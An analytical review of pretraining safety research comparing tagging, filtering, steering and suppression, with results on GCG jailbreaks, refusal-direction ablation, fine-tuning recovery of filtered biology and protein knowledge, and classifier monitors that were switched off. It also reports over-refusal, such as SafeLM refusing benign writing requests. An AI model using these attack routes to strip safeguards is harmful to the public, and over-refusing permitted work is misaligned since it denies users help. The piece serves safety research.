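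Li and colleagues also tested resistance to GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. The 95% confidence interval for that 7.5-point difference is about −2 to 17 points, assuming the two sets of replies are independent. Strong steering also did much more damage to the 10% model's general ability, and a damaged model may fail to give harmful answers because it can't answer anything well.

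### Tags as a rival to steering

None of these 4chan models had tags, but Li and colleagues compared them with the two tagging methods of Prabhumoye and colleagues, which add either a toxicity score or a plain-language instruction before the text. The score method got 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.71. The instruction method got 18.99 and 30.09, with a loss of 2.73.

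Tagging roughly halved the clean model's ToxiGen score but barely changed its score on the other benchmark. Weakly steering the 10% model worked better than both tagging methods on both benchmarks, with a lower loss. Li and colleagues suggest that tags distort the model's representation of ordinary language by adding artificial strings to its training text.

The comparison may be unfair to tags. The paper does not say whether the tagged models were trained on the 4chan data. If they were trained only on the clean corpus, they had very little toxic text to learn the toxic label from. In the original experiments, where about 4% of the text was toxic, the instruction method cut the probability of a toxic continuation by 61% on RealToxicityPrompts. The measures differ, but the much smaller fall on the same prompt set here, from 31.15 to 30.09, suggests that something about the later version made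 the method weaker.

Li and colleagues compared tags with steering and DPO as alternatives, but a developer could use them together. Their results show that toxic text can make DPO more effective, but not whether tagging that text would increase or reduce the gain. One could test this by training two models with the same 10% of 4chan data, one with tags and one without, and then giving both the same DPO training. Tags might give the model a clearer concept of toxicity, but they might also confine toxic writing to contexts where the tag appears, leaving DPO little to correct when the tag is absent.

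Castillo and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of labels. They trained a 412-million-parameter model with labels for thousands of text features, and an ordinary model of about the same size on the same data. They steered both toward a chosen concept while an attacker tried to undo the steering through the prompt. A judge rated how strongly the concept appeared in the replies, from 0 to 2. After the attacks, the labeled model scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model never exceeded 0.83 with any steering method.

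Both models were trained on the same text, so exposure can't explain the gap. However, the labeled model also had a separate network for processing its labels, and part of the gap may come from that design. We can't assume that a single tag in the text would have as large an effect. The concepts were also general, and being able to steer a model toward a concept doesn't guarantee being able to make it refuse a harmful request.

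### Adding the tag early or late

A developer who did not tag the pretraining text could add the tag during fine-tuning, which is far cheaper than repeating pretraining. In the comparison by Maini and colleagues, the late-tagged model complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the math training, against about 8% for the model tagged during pretraining. They conclude that late tagging is superficial and that even a little unrelated training undoes it.

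The early-tagged model apparently also had the rest of Maini and colleagues' recipe (rewritten text, refusals and moral education), but we can roughly correct for this using their other figures. Without Safe Beam Search, the full recipe lowered compliance from 38.8% to 23.0%. The same drop in percentage points would take the late-tagged model from 30% to about 14%, and the same proportional drop would take it to about 18%.

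That would leave 6 to 10 points of the 22-point gap attributable to early tagging. This estimate assumes that the late-tagged model also used Safe Beam Search, which the paper doesn't specify. If it didn't, some of the remaining gap comes from the search. Early tagging may well be better, but by much less than the comparison suggests.

The low attack success rate also came with frequent over-refusal. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM, the model Maini's team released, refused 33.2% of benign prompts, about twice as many as their own models did. *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 study of safety reflections in pretraining, reports that SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and refused to help with an advertisement for diapers.

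Much of SafeLM's refusal of benign prompts seems to come from post-training. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned its base model themselves, the model refused only 17.3% of benign prompts, but more attacks succeeded. A comparison of early and late tagging therefore needs to report both the refusal rate on benign prompts and the attack success rate.

Another experiment by Castillo and colleagues suggests that late conditioning can work well but hold up poorly under attack. They fine-tuned an ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations in which the prompt named the concept to express. It followed these instructions more strongly than their own 3-billion-parameter model, which had learned its labels in pretraining. But when an attacker optimized the input to remove the concept, the fine-tuned models kept only 33–42% of the effect, while the model with labels from pretraining kept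 at least 81%. The two had different pretraining data and designs, so this result only loosely supports tagging early.

### When to start during pretraining

A developer could introduce flagged text and tags at the start of pretraining or later. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared these options by applying the safety recipe of Maini and colleagues to models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The recipe began after 0% (from the start), 20%, 60% or 100% of the tokens, and the models read only safe text until then. The 100% model therefore never used the recipe and is a filtered model.

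They ran the experiment with tags and again without them, using only the rewritten text and refusals. They tested the models after pretraining, after fine-tuning on instructions and refusals, and after further training on math problems. They generated answers with Safe Beam Search and with ordinary decoding, which samples each token from the ten most probable and does not use the tag.

The best starting time depended on the decoding method:

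| Test | Ordinary decoding | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and refusal training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After math training | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

Safe Beam Search usually did best when tagging began at the start of pretraining. This makes sense because the search relies on accurate tag probabilities, and a model that sees tags throughout pretraining gets more training in predicting them. But starting early was not best against GCG, even with the search. Sam and colleagues found this surprising, and it means earlier tags don't always make a model easier to steer to safety.

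For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from learning general language before it learns about harm. The design can't separate this benefit from the effect of the amount of safety data. A model that starts seeing rewritten text and refusals at 20% of training has 480 billion tokens left, and one that starts at 60% has 240 billion. They reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of such data. That rules out the amount as the only cause, but the best result could still fall in the middle if more safety data helps and seeing it later also helps.

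With ordinary decoding, the 100% model was the least safe after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier finding that filtering alone increased compliance. The two results are not very independent, since the teams overlap and used the same recipe. The other models also had text written to teach safe behavior, so their advantage doesn't show that the original harmful text was useful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than only deleting discussions of badly behaved ones.

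Average scores on seven tests of general ability ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2% across the starting times. The largest difference was on trivia questions, where the model that used the recipe from the start got 12.7% right and the filtered model got 6.0%. Starting the recipe earlier made the model refuse ordinary requests slightly less often with ordinary decoding and slightly more often with Safe Beam Search.

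Timing also matters for a developer who wants to keep a model ignorant of a subject, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering became much less effective the longer they waited to begin. Training on safe text first and flagged text later is a reasonable schedule to try for refusals, but training on flagged text first and filtering it out later gives up much of the protection that filtering offers.

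### Whether tags separate harm more clearly

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activations to distinguish safe from unsafe web text. Starting earlier improved the separation slightly without tags and more with them, and the model that had tags from the start did best. This is one of the few direct comparisons of models with and without tags, and it seems to support the idea that a label gives the model a clearer concept of harm.

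The main result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured it at the last layer. A language model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of its final activations, so the score for the harmfulness tag is already a linear probe. A model that has learned when to predict the tag almost has to separate unsafe text from safe text there, whether or not it uses the distinction for anything else.

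The first and middle layers showed similar trends, though with weaker separation. These layers are better evidence that tags affect how the model processes the text, since they don't directly produce the score. But the model with tags may also have received more of the original harmful text, while the model without them relied on rewritten text. A stricter test would give both models text that is identical except for the tag tokens.

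The models that began at 0% had the clearest separation, but with ordinary decoding they were less safe than those that began at 20% or 60%. Clear separation helps methods that use it, such as Safe Beam Search, but may not make a model safer with other methods.

Training that makes a model's toxicity easier to reduce may also make it easier for an attacker to increase. Minder and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from their models' activations, a known way of disabling refusals. All of the models became vulnerable, and those with safety reflections in their pretraining text were affected most. The researchers suggest that a sharper representation of harm gives an attacker a better target. Anyone with an open-weight model can carry out this attack.

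### Results after further training

Two models can look equally safe right after fine-tuning and then respond differently to more training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining, when one received web text and the other safety text. After the same fine-tuning, the web version scored 89.5 on overall refusal and the safety version 88.2. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, and the safety version lost far less of its tendency to refuse. The researchers saw the same pattern with preference training, including in a one-billion-parameter model that had received just 500 million tokens of either kind of text. A developer who tests only after the first round of fine-tuning would miss such differences.

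Minder and colleagues tested when to add a more elaborate kind of annotation. They inserted short first-person reflections on right and wrong into about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half benign by token count. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, and another only near the end. Both then received the same fine-tuning. The model with early reflections made the misaligned choice 19 percentage points less often than the other on moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Late reflections worked as well or slightly better for resisting jailbreaks.

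In a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth as much training text, the advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Small experiments may therefore underestimate the value of starting early, although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Most of the advantage on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning the models on answers in the same style as the reflections, rather than on ordinary answers.

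Minder and colleagues also tested a variation on the smaller model that bears more directly on whether to keep harmful text. They left the harmful documents in place but trained the model to predict only the reflections on them. This model followed the written principles little better than an ordinary model did, though it resisted jailbreaks slightly more. So the reflections seem to work better when the model also learns from the documents they discuss. This supports keeping the text, but the finding may not apply to text marked only with a tag, which doesn't explain why something is wrong as a reflection does.

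Early reflections did not stop later fine-tuning from weakening refusals. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry education material, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2% for every model. This remedy is much cheaper than redesigning the pretraining corpus for a company that controls its own fine-tuning, but it offers no protection when someone else downloads the model and fine-tunes it without those examples.

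Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a larger controlled test of whether filtering's benefits last, using image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, they trained the same image model on collections of about 8 million images, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe. They gave each model 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 safe prompts. The model trained on no unsafe images produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the model trained on the most. On the safe prompts alone, the rate was near 1% for all the models.

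The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive, safe images. Unsafe output increased in all of them. Among the models trained on the full-sized collections, the fully filtered one had the largest increase, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The gap between it and the model trained on the most unsafe data shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points, but the order of the models did not change, and the filtered model still produced the fewest unsafe images.

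This is a reason not to assume that exposure always helps after post-training, but it doesn't contradict the DPO results. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned for visual appeal and did not try to train the models away from unsafe images. Before any correction, Li and colleagues' language models also produced more toxic output when trained on more toxic data. DPO reversed that pattern, and a similar method might do the same for images.

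## Measuring the security cost of retained knowledge

A model that learns from flagged text also learns its content. This hardly matters for toxic language, but for dangerous biology the developer has to ask how easily someone could extract the knowledge, and how much harder that would be if the model had never been trained on the text. The recovery cost, which is the further training needed to make up for what a filter removed, measures that difference.

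### Why a tag leaves the recovery cost near zero

Let M₀ be a model trained on everything, and M the model under test, with the same size and the same amount of pretraining. An attacker trains M further on text about the removed subject. If L is the loss on other text about that subject, where lower is better, then

recovery cost of M = the smallest n for which L(M after n more tokens) ≤ L(M₀).

Multiplying n by about six times the number of parameters gives the number of computing operations, and multiplying that by the rental price of chips per operation gives the cost in money. Most published figures leave out the work of finding suitable text and the expertise an attacker needs to train a model.

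M₀ has a recovery cost of zero by definition. A tag-conditioned model was trained on the same text, and with the harmful tag in front it should predict that text about as well as M₀ does, so its recovery cost should also be close to zero. The knowledge is in the model's weights, and the tag only affects when the model uses it. A developer can add obstacles, such as refusal training, but an attacker can remove them by changing the model's behavior, without teaching it any biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undid earlier tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

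This is a deduction from how tags work. No published experiment appears to compare a tagged model with a filtered one on biological knowledge.

### The nearest thing to a tagged biology model

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, come closest to such an experiment. They continued pretraining five released chat models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a collection of biology papers, putting a special token before each sentence that scored as hazardous. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the token came just before the answer and to refuse when it was absent. The token is absent when the public uses the model.

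Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The largest Qwen model's score fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because the model refused most of the questions. Its average on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. When the researchers left out the tagged answers and trained the model only to refuse, it scored 1.9% on WMDP-Bio, but its average on the ordinary questions dropped to 47.9%.

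In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the share of tagged answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing ordinary virology questions (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). This is the most direct evidence so far that retained knowledge helps a model refuse selectively in biology. It also shows a security risk, because the selectivity depends on knowledge that an attacker wants.

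Typing the token into a question didn't help a user of the hosted model. The refusal rate on hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps the weights, and their threat model excludes anyone who holds them. They also had no filtered model for comparison. All of their models already had hazardous knowledge, scoring at least 64% on the hazardous test before the experiment began.

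### What deletion achieved in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues made the most thorough study of deletion. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a word list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. A less strict version added a classifier in the second stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The classifier kept nearly half of the documents the word list had caught in that stage, which suggests that the stricter filter removed a lot of ordinary science.

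A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, lowered scores a little further. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of non-biological knowledge, common sense and reading.

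The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the test, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as any model with only post-training safeguards. Harmless training can also uncover knowledge that a safeguard has hidden, though it can't supply facts that the model never learned. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

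The filtered models' one weakness was to attacks that adjusted their internal activations. These attacks raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but failed on the harder version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would mean the models still lacked the knowledge.

Overcoming this protection costs little in computing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs less than $100 for someone who already has the skills and the text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens isn't much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, but they argue that good text is more likely to be the bottleneck. The WMDP researchers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets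 and tests together, so that figure overstates the price of the text alone. However, truly dangerous material would be harder to collect than their fairly harmless substitute. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the text could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm a model trained on it could do.

### Information supplied in the prompt

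Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract because they could still read technical prose and draw an answer from it, as one would expect of models that had kept their general scientific knowledge.

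Circuit breaking did prevent this, so combining it with filtering protected the models against fine-tuning or supplied text when an attacker used only one. No combination of defenses withstood both attacks together.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that looks up information adds little, because a person with a search tool could find the same information without it. This is convincing when one paper holds the answer, but less so for a model that can find and combine hundreds of papers, which takes a person years of training. Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently capable model might also learn a removed subject from a few examples in its prompt. They think filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about the subject, which gives a monitoring classifier much more text to inspect.

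The same ability is useful when a company keeps the weights private. The company could filter the training text for everyone and connect the model to a specialist database only for trusted users.

### Filtering at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have published results on filtering in their own models, and the effects look smaller. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models at Anthropic, one with and one without text that a classifier flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of documents. At their chosen cutoff, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, science, code, math or prose.

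They describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would score 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model had learned so little about the subject that there wasn't much to remove. The result shows that a filter can single out the hazardous material without obvious damage elsewhere, but not how much it would remove from a model that had learned the subject well. Chen and colleagues also left for future work the question of how well the reduction survives fine-tuning.

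Their most accurate classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet following written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1 on test documents written by versions of the same model. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suggest this happened because real web documents differ from the synthetic test documents. A developer who chose a classifier for tagging by its score on synthetic documents would make the same mistake.

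OpenAI's experience is more discouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss, for which OpenAI reduced the share of biology-related data in pretraining, with o4-mini, for which it did not. The two models have similar general ability, and gpt-oss was about as good at biology as that ability would predict, even though one would expect the filtering to put it behind o4-mini. The paper concludes that filtering brought no easy gains, and adds that an attacker might not gain much from extra biology training either. The two products differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. It still suggests that reducing the data on a subject may do very little when a model can learn the same facts from what remains.

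### How filtering scales

In the controlled experiments, filtering consistently removes more knowledge as models grow. Rathi and Radford measure this as a compute slowdown, by finding how early in training an unfiltered model reached the filtered model's loss on medical text. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model with token removal therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

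Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In their scaling experiment, they kept virology papers and removed papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in a rare programming language. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger one also learns specialist content that it can't get from just any text. The larger filtered models were also more resistant to fine-tuning on a fixed amount of text, about half a million tokens, partly because this was a smaller fraction of what they had trained on.

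The 7,000-fold figure describes how far behind the filtered model is before anyone attacks it. An attacker can close that gap much faster than its size suggests, because the model has already learned English and general science, and every token of fine-tuning is about medicine. Rathi and Radford also measured recovery, using as a baseline RMU, an unlearning method that tries to erase a subject after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovery after token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as recovery after RMU. The factor was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering. Token removal's advantage over document filtering is therefore more than 200-fold before an attack, but only about 9-fold in the fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery.

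Document filtering, the method most developers use, did poorly here. Undoing it took only 1.5 times as much work as undoing unlearning, even though an unlearned model, like a tagged model, has read all of the text.

These results also depend on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford flipped some token labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter cutoff can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text. Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training data and treated the rest as harmless. Their filtered model then reached the loss that an unfiltered model reaches after 85% of its training, so the filter achieved very little.

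### Recovery costs in *DETER*

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the knowledge in flagged text harder to recover by occasionally training the model to assign that text a lower probability, which they call suppression. Filtering sets a flagged document's term in the training objective to zero, tagging changes it to log π(c, x), and suppression changes it to −log π(x). They again used medicine as a stand-in, removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one suppression step on documents from the most medical part of the removed set.

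They then counted how many tokens of medical articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, each model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so one can work out what share of pretraining the attack represents:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to undo filtering | Share of pretraining | Tokens to undo filtering with suppression | Share of pretraining |
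|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.0058% | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.0027% | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million | 0.0012% | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

At the largest size, suppression meant that recovery took about 20 times as many tokens, with hardly any loss of general ability. But the amount of training needed was still small in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi themselves say. An attacker could undo filtering alone with about one token for every 200,000 used in pretraining, and filtering plus suppression with about one for every 10,000. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a single modern AI chip would need roughly 2 seconds for the first and 40 seconds for the second.

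The trend matters more than the levels because models this small raise little concern. With plain document filtering, the effort needed to recover the targeted knowledge didn't rise as pretraining grew ninefold. With suppression, it rose fivefold, roughly keeping pace with pretraining. If that continued, suppression would be much more useful for a large model, but four model sizes with one pretraining run each can't establish that it would. The researchers also used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model than for the others.

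### Why 100,000 tokens and 300 million tokens can both be right

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi found that 100,000 tokens were enough to undo it. These figures differ by a factor of 3,000, but they measure different things.

The 100,000-token figure is the point where the filtered model caught up. The 300-million-token figure is the length of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues chose to run. It shows how much training the filter withstood in their tests, but not how much the model would need to catch up. Their model was also almost seven times as large and was pretrained on about 27 times as much text. The attack came to about 0.06% of that pretraining.

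The largest difference is probably in how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked it factual questions. A model can get better at predicting articles without learning many facts, because articles have standard sections, stock phrases and a recognizable style. The *DETER* models were trained on educational web pages, so even the unfiltered model's training data probably included few journal articles. The first 100,000 tokens of the attack would therefore have taught the filtered model something the unfiltered one lacked, and it could match the unfiltered model's loss with less medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford used the same kinds of text for training and attack, so their recovery figures have the same problem, and document filtering may be better than the factor of 1.5 suggests.

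*DETER* offers some support for this reading. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model to 0.08% of pretraining, about eight times the training it needed to match the unfiltered model on PubMed articles. The suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, so two models can pass the same recovery test and differ in the knowledge they contain.

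For someone worried about weapons, the *Deep Ignorance* result is the more relevant of the two because it measures answers to questions, which are closer to the real concern than prediction loss. But its questions are short and factual. The ability to plan and troubleshoot laboratory work might take more training to recover, or less if the model can get the facts from its prompt and needs only the general skill.

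### Models of proteins and DNA

Developers often release models of protein and DNA sequences with open weights, and rely on filtering virus sequences out of the training data to make them safer. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) tests this safeguard on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed every known viral protein and its close relatives, about 5% of the training sequences.

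Filtering was selective and worked better in larger models. One test measured how well a model's predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements. At 3 billion parameters, a slightly narrower filter lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it unchanged on non-viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it.

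The effect of filtering varied a lot between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, a single family accounted for about 77% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. For some other families, filtering made almost no difference to results on the mutation test. A developer who looked only at the average effect could believe that a filter covered a group of viruses when it had little effect on that group.

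Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The model with 650 million parameters needed about a quarter as much compute. Because the larger model takes about four times as much compute to train on each token, the number of tokens needed for recovery may not have risen between these two sizes, although the study presents the result as recovery getting harder with scale.

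The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the sequences, which is reasonable because most are public. It also covers only one kind of attack, and others may be cheaper. On the other hand, these tests measure skill at predicting properties of proteins, and nobody has worked out how much danger a given gain in that skill adds.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used their BioRiskEval tests on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a genome model whose training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, or 0.72 chip-hours, the model could predict the sequences of a virus species it had never seen about as well as the harmless sequences from its own training. This was an easy case because the fine-tuning data included other species from the same genus. When an entire genus was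 held out, 1,000 steps brought only partial improvement in one experiment, and 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement in another. Recovering excluded knowledge therefore seems to depend on having text or sequences close to the ones the attacker cares about.

Fine-tuning for 28.9 chip-hours raised the average correlation for predicting the effects of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model. Wei and colleagues also reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, using a linear probe on the original model's activations. They conclude that the filter had left the relevant knowledge inside the model.

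That conclusion is probably too strong. The probe learned from 5,600 laboratory measurements, while the unfiltered protein model in the comparison did not use them. Wei and colleagues also ran the probe on Llama, an ordinary language model with no training on DNA sequences, and their figures imply that it reached about 0.10. So most of the probe's success may come from the measurements, with Evo 2 contributing the difference between 0.10 and 0.16. There was also no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to show how much capability the filter had removed.

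All of these correlations are low. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, later summarizes the work, putting Evo 2's correlation at around 0.2 and calling this far too low for reliable malicious use. The experiments show that the filter is easy to get around, but not that the model is dangerous.

### Open weights, fine-tuning access and chat access

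Recovery cost matters most for an open-weight model, because an attacker can train it in private for as long as they like. Only one person has to restore the missing knowledge, because others can use the result once it is shared. A tagged model still has the knowledge, so an attacker has nothing to restore. Filtering also protects less when a comparable unfiltered model is available to download, because an attacker can use that model instead of retraining the filtered one.

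Filtering and tagging differ most in practice when a company lets customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's computers. A customer who wants to teach a filtered model dangerous biology has to upload text about it, which the company can screen for. A tagged model already has the knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to weaken its refusals, which can happen by accident. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on harmless math or chemistry lessons weakened refusals, and a screen for hazardous text would not catch those lessons.

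Screening doesn't fully protect filtered models either. In the protein study, fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins only raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to an unfiltered model without that fine-tuning. Data that a filter allows can therefore restore part of what the filter was meant to remove, at least for skills that carry over between subjects.

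Recovery cost in the strict sense doesn't apply to someone who can only chat with a model, because they can't train it. The danger is that a jailbreak of a tagged model exposes the knowledge the model retained, while a filtered model has little to expose beyond what the user typed in or a search tool found. The company can add monitoring and separate classifiers, but for a tagged model these have to succeed every time.

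Lee and colleagues give an idea of how a marked model performs under these conditions when people ask their questions plainly. Their model refused 87.9% of hazardous open-ended questions. Three other language models judged that 6.9% of its replies contained some actionable detail, compared with 45.0% for the original model. It also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, so it was not yet a good assistant for a virologist. Models trained with two unlearning methods almost never refused and usually gave wrong answers instead, but a wrong answer can still include correct steps, and 14% to 17% of their replies contained actionable detail.

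A company that controls access can also offer more than one version of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The company could avoid pretraining twice by adding the missing material near the end of training. Roland and colleagues store each sensitive subject in a separate module during pretraining, so that one run can serve users with different permissions. As with tags, the developer decides which users can access which subjects, but it can also delete a module before releasing the model. In their experiments, the remaining model then resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one.

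## Getting recognition without leaving the knowledge in the released model

Developers have to choose between tagging and filtering only if the same weights must both recognize danger and answer users. Separating these jobs gives them more options, most commonly running a classifier alongside the model.

### A classifier beside the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the version that Anthropic uses. The developer first writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. The developer then generates synthetic examples from these rules and trains two classifiers on them, one to screen what users type and the other to screen the model's answer as it appears. When a new kind of jailbreak appears, the developer can revise the rules and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

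Such a classifier can learn to tell dangerous work from routine work within a subject, which a filtered model may be unable to do. This takes some hazardous knowledge, but the company keeps the classifier and its training examples private. The classifier only decides whether to block something, so a user can't get it to write out a protocol.

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a 2026 post on X why the company prefers classifiers to filtering. He granted that a model without knowledge of weapons would be safe even if someone jailbroke it or stole its weights. But when Anthropic filtered out only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, its models' abilities changed fairly little. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists.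 He also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to research subjects for themselves.

Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied that the field needed more evidence before turning against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering, whether its tests were textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In the *Deep Ignorance* work, replacing deleted documents with extra general biology text had made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge. He agreed that it would be hard to make a naive filter precise.

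Experiments published by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic answer some of this. Their filter was a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples, so it was not naive, and adding a list of weapons-related names didn't consistently improve it. But Wei didn't say whether he meant these experiments or later ones. A controlled comparison using models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly $75,000 per model, assuming an H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at a third of its peak speed. Anthropic could therefore answer most of O'Brien's questions fairly cheaply, although small models wouldn't show how filtering works in frontier models.

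Wei's point about tools is stronger because it doesn't depend on unpublished results. O'Brien's filtered models answered questions well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. If a hosted model needs a monitor to catch this kind of research anyway, the filter might seem redundant.

However, monitors can fail in ways that training-data filters don't. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges before the gap closed in April 2026. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, and the staff who read the suspicious ones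 found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap would have mattered less if the models had lacked dangerous biology knowledge.

Classifiers also get in the way of scientists. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology requests to a less capable model. In August 2026, after several weeks of rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, the company reported about 85% fewer diversions in its tests. The classifier still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Wei's worry about making models less useful for science therefore applies to classifiers too. But Anthropic changed what its classifier blocks within weeks, while a filter's mistakes last until the next pretraining run. A company can also make exceptions, as Anthropic does by giving some users models whose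 output the classifiers don't restrict.

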